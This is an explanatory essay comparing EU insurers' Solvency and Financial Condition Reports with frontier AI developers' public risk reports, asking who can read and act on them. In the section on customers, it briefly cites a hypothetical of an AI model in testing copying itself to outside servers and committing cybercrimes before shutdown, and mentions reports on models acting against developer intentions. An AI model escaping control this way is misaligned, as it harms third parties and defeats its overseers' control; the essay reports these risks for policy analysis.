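# Who public risk reports serve: insurance policyholders and the publics affected by frontier AI

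## Public risk reports in insurance and in frontier AI

In a public risk report, a firm tells outsiders what could go wrong and how it manages those risks. Insurance companies in the European Union have to publish one every year, and developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to publish them too. Both kinds of report list the dangers, describe the safeguards, and give the firm's own judgment of how much danger remains, but different people stand to lose if that judgment is wrong.

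A forty-year-old woman choosing where to put her pension savings can use an insurer's public risk report to help judge whether the company will be able to pay her the monthly income it offers from the age of 67. If the report worries her, she can sign with a competitor. A man who has never used a chatbot can still be harmed if a stranger uses an AI model to help break into his local hospital's computers, or to help make a pathogen that infects him. The company that built the model may well have published a report on those dangers, but he is not its customer, so he cannot switch to a competitor, and he probably does not know that the report exists.

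### Insurers and the people they owe

An insurance customer pays premiums now, and the insurer promises to pay out if a stated event happens, such as a fire, an illness or the customer's retirement. The person or firm that holds the contract is the policyholder. A beneficiary is someone else named in the contract to receive the money, such as a widow under her husband's life insurance. With a pension, the insurer can pay out forty years after receiving a premium, and it invests the money in the meantime.

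Investors are a separate group who buy the insurer's shares or lend to it in the hope of a return. Their capital absorbs losses before those losses reduce what policyholders can claim. Both groups therefore have a financial interest in whether the insurer is solvent, meaning able to pay what it owes.

In the EU, the main public risk report for insurers is the Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR), which they publish each year under the Solvency II rules. It covers the company's business and performance, its governance, its risks and the capital it holds against them. It must also contain a summary that policyholders and beneficiaries can understand. This summary should point out any material changes over the reporting period, according to *The Standard Formula* (2024), a guide from the law firm Skadden.

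Insurers sometimes describe the readership of these reports more broadly than legislators do. Zurich's web page introducing its *Solvency and Financial Condition Report* presents it as an overview for "the general public". The European Union directive that amended Solvency II in 2025 divides the report into one part for policyholders and beneficiaries and another for analysts and other market professionals. Nearly everyone in those groups has a claim on an insurer, has money in one, or advises people who do.

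### Frontier AI developers and their reports

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent inspection of these companies, counts a system as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best ones. "General-purpose" means that a single model can answer questions, write and run software, browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. Customers pay for this breadth, but it also means that a model able to help a biology student may be able to help someone who intends harm.

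These companies publish two main kinds of document about risk. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its tests, capabilities and safeguards. A periodic risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date. Anthropic (2026) committed in February to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions. Each report is meant to explain how the models' capabilities, the specific ways they might cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and to assess the overall risk. The reports are long, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than sixty pages on the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high.

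Governments have started to require AI developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic, which cites laws in California and New York and the EU's codes of practice. Developers' investors get a separate document. Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares to the public contains 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

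This section is about public reports, but both kinds of firm also report confidentially to authorities. EU insurers, for instance, send their supervisors a Regular Supervisory Report. The *Revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, distinguish this report from the public SFCR.

### Losses inside and outside the contract

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Factory smoke is the textbook example, because neither the factory nor its customers pay for the harm to neighbours' health. Much of the harm that AI risk reports describe is also an externality. If a developer sells access to a model and the customer uses it to attack a hospital, the cost falls on patients who took no part in the sale. Those patients are third parties, meaning people whom a firm's activity can harm but who have no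 contract with the firm and no investment in it.

An affected public is a wider group that includes everyone exposed to the same consequences of a firm's activity, whether or not they deal with the firm. If someone used a model to help start an epidemic, the developer's subscribers would be part of the affected public like everyone else, and cancelling their subscriptions would not protect them.

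AI systems can also harm the people who pay for them, and an insurer's troubles can spread beyond its policyholders. Brundage and colleagues list false medical information and faulty code among the failures that AI developers already have to prevent. The European Union directive acknowledges that insurance activities could set off or amplify risks to financial stability.

Insurance and frontier AI differ in who bears most of the loss. If an insurer fails, the loss falls mainly on people who hold a contract with the company or a stake in it. Brundage and colleagues argue that with frontier AI, people outside the companies, including users and investors, live with "outcomes that they have little ability to scrutinize or contest". Third parties have even less influence over the developer than users or investors do, because they have no payments to stop or shares to sell.

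### How disclosure is supposed to work

Publishing a risk makes people safer only if a series of other things happens first. The best-known account of that series is in *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen public policies, most of them American, that require organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose, as with nutrition labels, company accounts and school report cards. The three scholars began as sceptics and, by their own description, ended as pragmatists, because they found that some of the policies were costly failures and others clearly worked. To find out where the failures occurred, they drew up what they call the action cycle, which in simplified form has four steps.

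1. Information reaches a reader.
2. The reader understands it.
3. The reader acts on it.
4. The firm notices what readers are doing and changes its own conduct in response.

The cycle can work even if readers act only in their own interest and the firm cares only about its revenue or reputation. Readers can also act in ways other than buying. American banks, for example, must publish data on their mortgage lending, and community groups have used the figures to press banks for fairer treatment of their neighbourhoods. Fung and colleagues call this a political pathway, as opposed to an economic one. The political pathway matters a good deal for people who are not a firm's customers.

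The cycle also constrains companies less than ordinary regulation does. Under a safety rule a company knows what it must do, and under a pollution tax it knows what each ton of pollution will cost. A disclosure law only requires it to publish information. Readers don't have to act on that information, and if they do, the company doesn't have to respond. Even a company that pays attention often can't tell what readers objected to, because customers who leave seldom say which fact made them leave.

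The following sections examine where each of the four steps holds and where it fails, for insurers and for frontier AI developers.

### The example of restaurant hygiene grades

The standard example is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later, the county government voted to make restaurants display their latest inspection result in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but now diners could see the result as a letter from A to C. The letter is based on a 100-point checklist, and inspectors take off points for rodent droppings, unsafe food storage or staff who fail to wash their hands (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005, *From Food to Finance*).

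All four steps are easy to see here. The grade is posted at the door, so the diner sees it while deciding where to eat. She knows from school what a C means. She can act on it with little effort by walking to the next restaurant. A manager who loses customers this way has a reason to clean the kitchen before the next inspection.

Even the first step can depend on a legal requirement. The United Kingdom has a similar scheme, with a top rating of 5. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme Audit of Display and Business Survey*, businesses must by law display their rating in Wales and Northern Ireland but not in England. A small English business with a rating of 3 told researchers for the agency why it did not display it: "If we got a 5, we would have displayed it." When display is voluntary, diners are less likely to see the low ratings, which they most need to know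 about.

How well do the grades work? The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection results, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions before and after the cards appeared. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score at all; afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Those two findings bear on the third and fourth steps, since they suggest that diners acted and that restaurants responded. (They also found only small differences in hygiene between compulsory and voluntary display. As they caution, though, restaurants with a choice may have expected to lose it soon.)

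Inspection scores could have risen because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. Jin and Leslie addressed this question with hospital data, which showed a 20 percent fall in admissions for foodborne illness. Officials and commentators in many other places cited that figure when they argued for grades of their own.

The original result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced it and extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer series showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades came in, so illness was due to fall sharply there anyway. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same "effect". Jin and Leslie (2019),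 in a reply with the same title, defended their conclusion but agreed that the decline in Los Angeles is statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and they offer no evidence against them. But the hospital data were the main reason to believe that better scores meant cleaner kitchens, so doubts about the data also weaken that belief. The Transparency Policy Project (2015), whose directors wrote *Full Disclosure*, reports later research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. Diners probably did respond to the grades and restaurants to the diners, but the gain in public health remains unproven.

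Fung and colleagues draw a distinction that fits this result, although their book treats the Los Angeles grades as a success. A disclosure policy has effects when readers change what they do, but it is effective only when the firms' response advances the policy's purpose. For example, nutrition labels have an effect when shoppers who read them switch to cookies with less sugar and more saturated fat, but the switch does not improve the shoppers' heart health.

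### When readers do not use what they are given

Most people do not seek out information. They make good-enough decisions by habit and rule of thumb. Fung and colleagues conclude that people work new information into that routine only if they expect it to help them get something they want, receive it in a usable form when and where they decide, and can understand it. Los Angeles diners had all of this at the restaurant door, but other readers have had much less.

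The stakes were much higher in hospitals than in restaurants. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Some hospitals were ten times safer than others, so a well-informed choice could have saved a patient's life. Several states required hospitals to disclose errors, but Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, judged these requirements ineffective. One reason was that errors are hard to define and easy to hide. Surveys also suggested that most patients paid no attention to existing hospital report cards. They relied on their doctors, families and friends, and many had little choice anyway, because hospital stays are often unplanned and location and insurance narrow the options.

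American workers who handle dangerous chemicals had trouble at two steps of the cycle. Since 1983 their employers have had to provide a data sheet on each hazardous substance, listing its dangers, precautions and emergency procedures. The sheets are highly technical, and one study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the content. Clearer writing could raise that figure, but it would do less about the second obstacle. A worker who fully understands the sheet must still either find another job or persuade a manager to use a different chemical, and many workers find both prospects daunting.

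## How insurance disclosure serves policyholders and investors

Unlike the chemical worker, a driver who has doubts about her car insurer can easily act on them by switching to another insurer when her policy runs out. But many insurance customers have trouble earlier in the action cycle, with finding and understanding the SFCR.

### What the report contains

Under the rules that apply until January 2027, every SFCR has the same five chapters. Gatzert and Heidinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Market Reactions to the First Solvency and Financial Condition Reports*, set out what goes in each:

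- Business and performance: what the insurer sells and where, and how it did from underwriting (broadly, premiums minus claims and costs) and from investing.
- System of governance: how the insurer organises its risk management, internal controls, internal audit and actuarial work.
- Risk profile: its exposure to unexpected claims, market losses, borrowers who default, shortages of cash and operational failures, with the steps it takes to reduce each of them.
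- Valuation: how it put a value on its assets and debts, and why the figures differ from those in its ordinary accounts.
- Capital management: how much capital it has, how good that capital is, and how much the rules require.

Standard tables of figures accompany the text, which makes it easier to compare one insurer with another.

### The solvency ratio

Readers who want a single number usually look in the last chapter for the solvency ratio, which compares the capital an insurer has with the capital it must have.

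The capital it has goes by the name of own funds. This is roughly what would remain if the insurer paid everything it owed. Suppose an insurer has investments worth €1,000 million and expects to owe its policyholders €820 million. Its own funds are €180 million. The capital it must have is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which in this example is €100 million. So:

solvency ratio = own funds / SCR = 180 / 100 = 180%

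EU law defines the SCR as enough capital to absorb a loss that happens only once in 200 years. If L is the fall in the insurer's own funds over the next twelve months, the SCR is the amount for which

P(L > SCR) = 0.5%

In a year as bad as that, the insurer in the example would lose €100 million and still have €80 million more than it owes. It could pay its policyholders, but assuming the requirement stayed the same, its ratio would drop to 80% and it would have to find more capital.

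A ratio of 180% does not make an insurer 1.8 times as safe as one at 100%. How much safety the extra €80 million adds depends on how quickly losses above €100 million become rarer, which the ratio does not measure. The one-in-200 chance also covers only a single year, while a pension contract can last for decades. If an insurer began each of forty years with exactly the required capital, and each year's losses were independent of the others, the chance of at least one loss bigger than its capital would be 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. This calculation shows how much a long-term saver depends on what managers and supervisors do after she signs, but it does not forecast how many insurers will fail, because insurers usually hold more than the minimum and supervisors step in when capital runs down.

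The ratio also depends on how the insurer calculates it. The insurer can calculate the requirement in five ways, from a simplified standard formula to a full model of its own. The value of its debts depends on the interest rate it assumes. A pension payment due in thirty years counts for less than its face value because money invested now should grow in the meantime, and a higher assumed rate lowers the debt's present value. Solvency II allows several adjustments and transitional measures that affect this calculation. If removing them raised the debts in the example from €820 million to €850 million, own funds would fall to €150 million and the ratio to 150%, even though the insurer's investments and promises were unchanged.

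Differences of this size are common. Gatzert and Heidinger looked at the first SFCRs of 48 listed insurers and found an average ratio of 198% as reported and 176% without the adjustments. The lowest ratios were 66% as reported and −56% without the adjustments. A negative ratio means that own funds are below zero.

### What a reader can do about a weak insurer

Someone who has not yet bought a policy has the most freedom, because she can choose a competitor or refuse to pay as much. Gatzert and Heidinger cite an experiment by Zimmer and colleagues (2009) in which people were willing to pay less for insurance when the insurer was more likely to default. Customers with yearly contracts, such as most car and home policies, get a similar choice at each renewal.

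The customers who depend on an insurer the longest tend to have the fewest ways to leave. To leave, a life insurance or pension customer may have to surrender the policy, which means ending it early for its cash value, often less than the policy would be worth if she kept it. If her health has worsened since she signed, she may not find another life insurer at a price she can afford. A retiree who already draws a guaranteed lifetime income usually can't leave at all, although he may depend on the insurer for another thirty years.

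Surrender can also hurt the customers who stay. If many people leave at once, the insurer may have to sell investments quickly at poor prices, which leaves less money to back the remaining policies. Readers who fear the insurer will fail can protect themselves by leaving early, but if many do so, they can cause that failure.

Investors can respond to disclosures more easily than policyholders can. A shareholder in a listed insurer can sell in seconds, and a lender can demand a higher yield before buying the insurer's next bond. Both reactions make it more expensive for the insurer to raise money, which its managers will notice sooner than the loss of a few customers.

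### Why small policyholders need a representative

Even a policyholder who is free to leave has little reason to study an SFCR. Suppose a proper check of an insurer costs €2,000 in expert fees, and an early warning would be worth €5 on average to each of its 100,000 policyholders. Together they would gain €500,000, but no policyholder will spend €2,000 to gain €5, and each can hope someone else will pay.

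The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole built a theory of regulation around this problem in *The Prudential Regulation of Banks* (1994). Shareholders control an ordinary company while it does well. When it does badly, control shifts towards its lenders, who gain little from a risky recovery plan and could lose a lot if it fails. This works because the lenders are often banks or other large creditors with the expertise to monitor the company and enough at stake to do so. But a bank's own creditors are largely depositors. Few of them know how to judge a bank, and because there are so many, each has only a small part of the total at stake. Dewatripont and Tirole's representation hypothesis is that such creditors need someone to monitor the bank and intervene for them, and that this is a supervisor's main job.

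The argument also applies to insurers, whose main creditors are their policyholders, and the design of Solvency II fits it well. An insurer that falls below its SCR must give its supervisor a recovery plan. An insurer that falls below a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR), and cannot quickly recover loses its licence. Shareholders thus lose control in stages as the capital that protects policyholders runs out. The supervisor doesn't have to rely on the SFCR, since it receives confidential reports and can ask for more.

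Solvency II requires insurers to publish reports on their risks because its designers wanted outsiders, as well as the supervisor, to put pressure on insurers. Economists call this outside pressure market discipline. Customers and investors respond to an insurer's risks, which leads the insurer to take fewer of them. Whether this works depends partly on whether anybody responds.

### Do customers respond?

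The best-known evidence comes from American property and casualty insurers, which cover things like cars, buildings and legal liability. *Market Discipline in Property/Casualty Insurance* (Epermanis and Harrington, 2006) tracked premium growth at a large panel of these insurers around changes in their financial strength ratings, the grades that agencies such as A.M. Best give to an insurer's ability to pay claims. Premiums fell significantly in the year of a downgrade and the year after. The falls were larger for insurers whose ratings were already low, and larger still for those that dropped below A−, which many corporate buyers treat as the minimum.

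German customers seem to behave in much the same way. Eling and Schmit (2012), whose results Gatzert and Heidinger summarise, found that premiums fell and more life insurance customers ended their policies after an insurer was downgraded or complaints about it rose. The evidence that customers rewarded insurers for good news was less clear.

Both studies suggest that the third step of the cycle happens in insurance. But the customers in them reacted to ratings and complaints, and neither study shows a policyholder reading a solvency report. An SFCR gives policyholders the kind of technical material that an intermediary reads and reduces to a short grade when it issues a rating. The first SFCRs ranged from about 5,600 to 171,000 words, and their sentences averaged 35 words, compared with 27 in American companies' annual filings. One report with long lists and no full stops raises the average,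 but the median is still 32. Gatzert and Heidinger found the SFCRs harder to read, on average, than the same insurers' annual reports.

Few policyholders probably read insurers' Solvency and Financial Condition Reports (SFCRs) to the end. Insurance Europe's *Response to EC Solvency II Better Regulation consultation* (2025) describes the SFCR as "hardly consulted by the public". Insurance Europe is the industry's trade federation and wants its members to publish less, so it has an interest in that being true, and it gives no readership figures. Still, the length and language of the reports make the claim plausible.

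### Do investors respond?

Share prices offer a more direct test, because insurers publish their SFCRs on known dates. Gatzert and Heidinger studied the first round, in 2017, using 48 listed insurers from 15 countries that together collected more than 42% of Europe's premiums. For each insurer, they used the previous 250 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then added up the daily differences between actual and expected returns from the day of publication to the fifth trading day afterwards.

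On average, the shares did 0.27% better than expected, which is too little to distinguish from zero. That could mean investors ignored the reports, or that good and bad news cancelled out. To find out which, Gatzert and Heidinger looked at the fifth of insurers with the weakest unadjusted solvency ratios. Those insurers' shares did 2.49% worse than expected, a statistically significant difference. The fifth with the strongest ratios had no significant gain.

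In the full sample, share-price reactions were better for insurers with higher unadjusted ratios and worse for those with higher capital requirements. Key figures mattered more than tone, length or readability. The unadjusted ratio might well have moved prices because most insurers first published it in the SFCR. Only Munich Re had already included it in its annual report, whereas most of the insurers had given the ordinary ratio in theirs, though sometimes as a preliminary figure.

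A later study, the German doctoral dissertation *Marktdisziplin im Finanzsektor* (Rohatsch, 2024), found a less consistent pattern. It covered reports from 2017 to 2021 and followed prices over as many as 41 trading days around publication. The reactions varied greatly in strength and direction, and significant ones often appeared only three or four weeks after publication. Investors may have needed that time to digest the reports, but other news can also move prices over such a long period, and Rohatsch acknowledges that she could not rule this out.

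She found that shares of insurers with low unadjusted ratios rose relative to expectations, the opposite of the earlier results. Since she had formed the group by the same criteria, she concludes that the difference comes from which insurers were in the sample. The finding changes sign between samples, so it is poor evidence that investors reliably punish a weak SFCR.

Rohatsch also found that share prices fell further after a ratings downgrade than after the publication of an SFCR, and that the first significant reaction came within one trading day. She suggests that investors have more practice with ratings and can judge a single symbol faster than a long report. However, her ratings samples were small, and fewer of the results in them were statistically significant. She concludes that market discipline is at least weakly present, that supervisors are still necessary, and that simpler reports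 might work better.

### One report in two parts

European legislators also think the SFCR needs simplifying, at least for policyholders. Directive (EU) 2025/2 splits it into a policyholder part and a professional part from 30 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), published in the EU's official journal in February 2026 as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269, sets out the details. Insurers must publish both parts together. Lowet, a consultant and lobbyist on EU affairs, writes in *Waiting for the European Single Access Point to see some SII review improvements?* (2025) that the first reports in the new form will cover 2027 and come out in the spring of 2028.

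The main contents of the two parts are as follows.

| Subject | For policyholders and beneficiaries | For market professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Business and performance | The insurer's name, main shareholders and group; its supervisor's contact details; major events that affected its risks; a simple account of underwriting and investment results | Fuller details of ownership, lines of business and regions; the external auditor; income, expenses, gains and losses, with the previous year for comparison |
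| Governance | No separate section | The board and its committees; pay policy; large transactions with shareholders and directors; critical work done by outside suppliers |
| Valuation | No separate section | Methods and assumptions for assets and debts; uncertainty in the estimates; differences from the ordinary accounts |
| Capital | A short definition of the SCR and MCR; the amounts, own funds and ratios for this year and last; any breach, with its cause, consequences and remedy | Own funds by quality; the SCR by type of risk; the workings of any internal model; the effect of removing adjustments; sensitivity to material risks |
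| Risks | Material risks, how they have changed and what the insurer does to reduce them | Concentrations of risk, liquidity, risks off the balance sheet and methods of reducing risk |
| Sustainability | Sustainability risks; whether the insurer publishes certain sustainability plans, with a link | The same statement and link; targets for managing these risks; exposure to climate change |

The policyholder part can be at most five pages long, but an insurer may not omit or shorten required information to meet the limit. A customer in another EU country where the insurer does business can ask for this part in an official language of that country, and the insurer must provide it within ten working days. The insurer may use machine translation if it says so. These rules address understanding, the second step of the action cycle, far more directly than the old ones did.

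The European Commission prescribes the wording insurers must use to explain their capital requirements. According to this text, policyholders can take "reasonable assurance" from the Solvency Capital Requirement that the insurer will pay them on time. The text refers to significant unforeseen losses over one year but omits the one-in-200 figure, so readers don't learn how strong the assurance is meant to be.

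The policyholder part also leaves out the ratio without adjustments. The European Union directive's rationale is that this information should not be assumed to be relevant to an average policyholder's decisions. That is defensible, since the adjustments are lawful and hard to explain in a few lines. But the unadjusted ratio is also the figure that was new to investors in 2017. In the earlier example, the policyholder would see only 180%, while the analyst would see both 180% and 150%. The policyholder has to hope that the analyst or the insurance supervisor will use the difference.

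The reports will remain awkward to find for a while. An insurer with a website must keep both parts of its report there for at least five years, but anyone comparing companies has to visit each one's site. Lowet counts more than 2,000 insurers and reinsurers, and the only central collection she mentions is on the Central Bank of Ireland's website. An EU-wide access point will start collecting the reports in 2030. A corporate group's own report contains only the professional part, so a customer who knows her insurer by the group's brand must first find out which subsidiary issued her policy.

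Small and simple insurers can limit the professional part to figures if they publish a full report every three years. Reinsurers, which sell insurance to other insurers, can skip the policyholder part. Most other insurers will need an outside auditor to check the balance sheet in the SFCR. Forvis Mazars' *The Solvency II revision*, an article from an accounting firm, notes that in some countries this will be the first required external audit of any Solvency II figures. Insurers get four more weeks to publish, to allow time for the audit. The audit also helps people who read only the policyholder part, because its main figures come from the same balance sheet.

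### What insurers object to

Insurance Europe welcomed parts of the draft rules, including the standard definition of the capital requirements and permission to link to other documents. It complained more generally that the SFCR takes considerable effort to prepare for very little use. It also thought the policyholder part went beyond its purpose. It considered information about underwriting results, the SCR and the MCR too complex for policyholders and not relevant to them, and preferred a simple statement of the solvency ratio.

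The European Commission kept those items in the final version. Insurance Europe's proposal would certainly have been easier to read, but a customer cannot tell from a ratio alone why it fell or whether the insurer has broken the rules. Five pages is a modest requirement for a company that may hold her pension.

Insurance Europe also opposed publishing results without the adjustments. It argued that the adjustments are an integral part of Solvency II, that supervisors already receive the unadjusted figures, and that the public might treat the unadjusted result as a "shadow SCR", a second, unofficial capital requirement. The Commission kept this disclosure too. Insurance Europe's concern assumes that outsiders will pay attention to the number, but it also claimed that hardly anyone reads the report. Both can be true if analysts read the report even though the general public does not.

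Insurance Europe had more success with sensitivity analysis, which estimates how an insurer's capital would respond to shocks such as a fall in share prices. The draft contained a fixed list of scenarios, which it called arbitrary and laborious. The final text has no such list. Insurers instead report the methods, assumptions and results of their own analysis of their material risks. This saves them work but will make the results harder to compare.

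### Guarantee schemes and accident victims

Many countries have guarantee schemes that pay some or all of the claims on a failed insurer, usually with money from the surviving insurers. These schemes protect people who could not have judged the insurer for themselves, but they also give customers less reason to check an insurer's finances. A customer who expects full compensation can buy the cheapest policy and ignore the solvency ratio, so a weak insurer can keep attracting customers with low prices.

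Epermanis and Harrington's study offers some evidence of this effect. Premiums fell after a downgrade mainly in commercial insurance, where buyers had more to lose because the American guarantee funds gave them narrower protection than they gave households. But businesses are also more likely than households to have brokers and in-house experts who follow ratings, which may explain some of the difference.

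Insurance also affects people who never chose the insurer. When a driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist claims on the driver's liability insurance. She probably learns the insurer's name only after the accident. The driver chose the insurer, but he had less reason to choose carefully because the policy pays for her injuries, not his. If the insurer fails, he still owes her the money but may not have it.

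The original 2009 Solvency II directive counts anyone with a right under an insurance contract as a beneficiary. That can include the cyclist where the law lets her claim directly from the driver's insurer, so the five-page part is arguably written for her as well. But she probably couldn't use it to protect herself, because she would have to check the insurer of every driver on the road and persuade those with weak insurers to switch.

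The 2025 directive takes some account of accident victims in its rule for captives, which are insurers that a company sets up mainly to insure its own group. A captive can normally skip the policyholder part of the report because its customers are insiders. It loses that exemption if it sells compulsory third-party liability cover, since strangers may then depend on it for compensation. The policyholder part may help a supervisor or an analyst, but it gives an accident victim no more choice than before.

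The cyclist is protected mainly by rules that apply whether or not she has heard of an SFCR. Drivers have to buy liability insurance, and supervisors monitor the companies that sell it. Since a 2021 reform, EU law has also required each member state to have a body that compensates road accident victims when the responsible driver's insurer is insolvent.

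## Who bears the risks of frontier AI and what they can do about them

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. Like the injured cyclist, the patients did not choose the company involved. But unlike drivers, AI developers have no general obligation to buy liability insurance, and if the developer cannot pay the patients, there is no equivalent of the road accident compensation bodies to pay them instead.

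The table compares patients and the other groups at risk with policyholders. "Can leave" means people can end their own exposure to the risk. The groups overlap, so a Canadian nurse who pays for a chatbot belongs to at least three of them.

| Group | Contract with the firm | Can leave | Can influence the price | Can sue | Can vote on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance policyholders | Yes | Often at renewal; seldom with a pension | A little, by choosing a competitor | Yes, for unpaid claims | Yes, and a supervisor acts for them |
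| Paying users of AI | Yes | Only from harm in their own use | A little, by cancelling | Yes, but the terms of service may limit claims | Yes, where they live |
| Businesses that build on a model | Yes | With effort, to one of a few rivals | Yes, if they are large | Yes, within the contract; their own customers can also sue them | No, but they can lobby |
| Workers whose jobs AI changes | Usually only with their employer | They can change jobs, but the new job may be exposed too | No | Rarely over a lost job | Yes, where they live |
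| Bystanders | No | No | No | Yes, if they can show that the developer is responsible | Yes, where they live |
| People in other countries | Only if they are customers | No | Only as customers | Yes, but perhaps in a distant court | Not in the developer's home country |
| Future people | No | No | No | Not yet, and the firm may be gone by then | No |

### Customers can escape only some of the risk

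A subscriber who keeps getting bad advice from a chatbot can cancel, which gives the developer a reason to fix the faults that customers notice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls harm to customers a product accident and harm to third parties a non-product accident. One of his examples of a non-product accident is a model that is still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He concludes from his review of the economic literature that market pressure helps prevent product accidents but does much less to prevent non-product accidents. A developer will win customers if it stops its chatbot from making things up, but it may win none by making a rare catastrophe rarer, because customers see no difference in the product.

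Even customers have trouble judging what they buy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compared them to people who depend on aviation software but can't assess its safety. Customers can also lose rights by signing a contract, which bystanders haven't done. Providers of AI legal services, for example, frequently use their terms of service to limit what users can claim, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026).

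Businesses that build products on a developer's model have more bargaining power than individual subscribers, but few other providers to choose from. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI agent insurance whose contributors include staff of insurers and AI developers. These businesses may also have to pay for other people's injuries. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write Directive 2024/2853 on defective products into national law. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Such a company has a strong financial reason to read the developer's risk report.

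### Bystanders in court

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family and then six people at the local secondary school. She had used ChatGPT, and survivors, including teachers, students and a principal, have sued OpenAI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), their complaints allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack. They also allege that a safety team recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders overruled it and only deactivated the account. She then opened another. OpenAI disputes parts of this account, including who made the decision, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not reporting her.

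By September OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers and wrongful deaths, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. So people without a contract can sue, but winning is harder. OpenAI has asked the Californian court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A policyholder with an unpaid claim usually has a simpler argument, because her contract sets out what the insurer owes her.

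A public risk report probably could not have protected the students, because the warning signs were in one user's private chats and only the company or the police could have acted on them. But the company can use a report to publish its rule for when it contacts the police. Legislators, journalists and parents could then object to a bad rule before someone dies because of it. This use of disclosure has nothing to do with choosing a product.

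A foreign victim who wins at home may also find the judgment hard to enforce if the developer has few assets in that country, as Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability*. Weil is a law professor and one of the strongest advocates of using liability to govern AI, so his list of its weaknesses carries some weight. Residents of British Columbia also cannot vote in California or US congressional elections. The province has now sued OpenAI, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. A government that sues after its residents are hurt acts for a scattered group, somewhat as an insurance supervisor does, but much later.

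Courts offer even less to workers and future people. Liability works best when a plaintiff can trace an injury to a particular company's actions. Weil doubts that liability can deal with structural harms, and Askell and colleagues count joblessness among AI's structural risks. Someone who loses her job because her employer's competitors automated first would struggle to identify anyone to sue. Future people depend entirely on what others do for them now.

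For most people without a contract, political influence matters more than economic influence, and they can still help shape the rules. The EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive such rules. In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

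### When the firm cannot pay

Winning a lawsuit is worth little if the defendant has no money. Shareholders in most companies have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. This makes it much easier to raise money for risky ventures, but it also leaves other people to bear any losses the company can't pay for.

If an insurer owes its policyholders $10 billion and has assets of $9 billion, its shareholders lose their investment and $1 billion is still missing. Unless a guarantee scheme compensates them, the policyholders share that loss and get about 90 cents on the dollar. The insurer writes its Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) for these policyholders, who could find the gap there as own funds of minus $1 billion.

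Now take an AI developer with assets of $50 billion and suppose that, each year, there is a 0.1% chance that its models cause a loss of $1 trillion. (The figures are invented.) Let p be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L the loss and A the developer's assets. Then:

expected loss = p × L = 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion a year

developer's expected payment = p × min(L, A) = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

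The term min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. Other people bear the remaining $950 million a year, or 95% of the expected loss. They need not be the developer's customers, and the developer's accounts would show no shortfall before the catastrophe.

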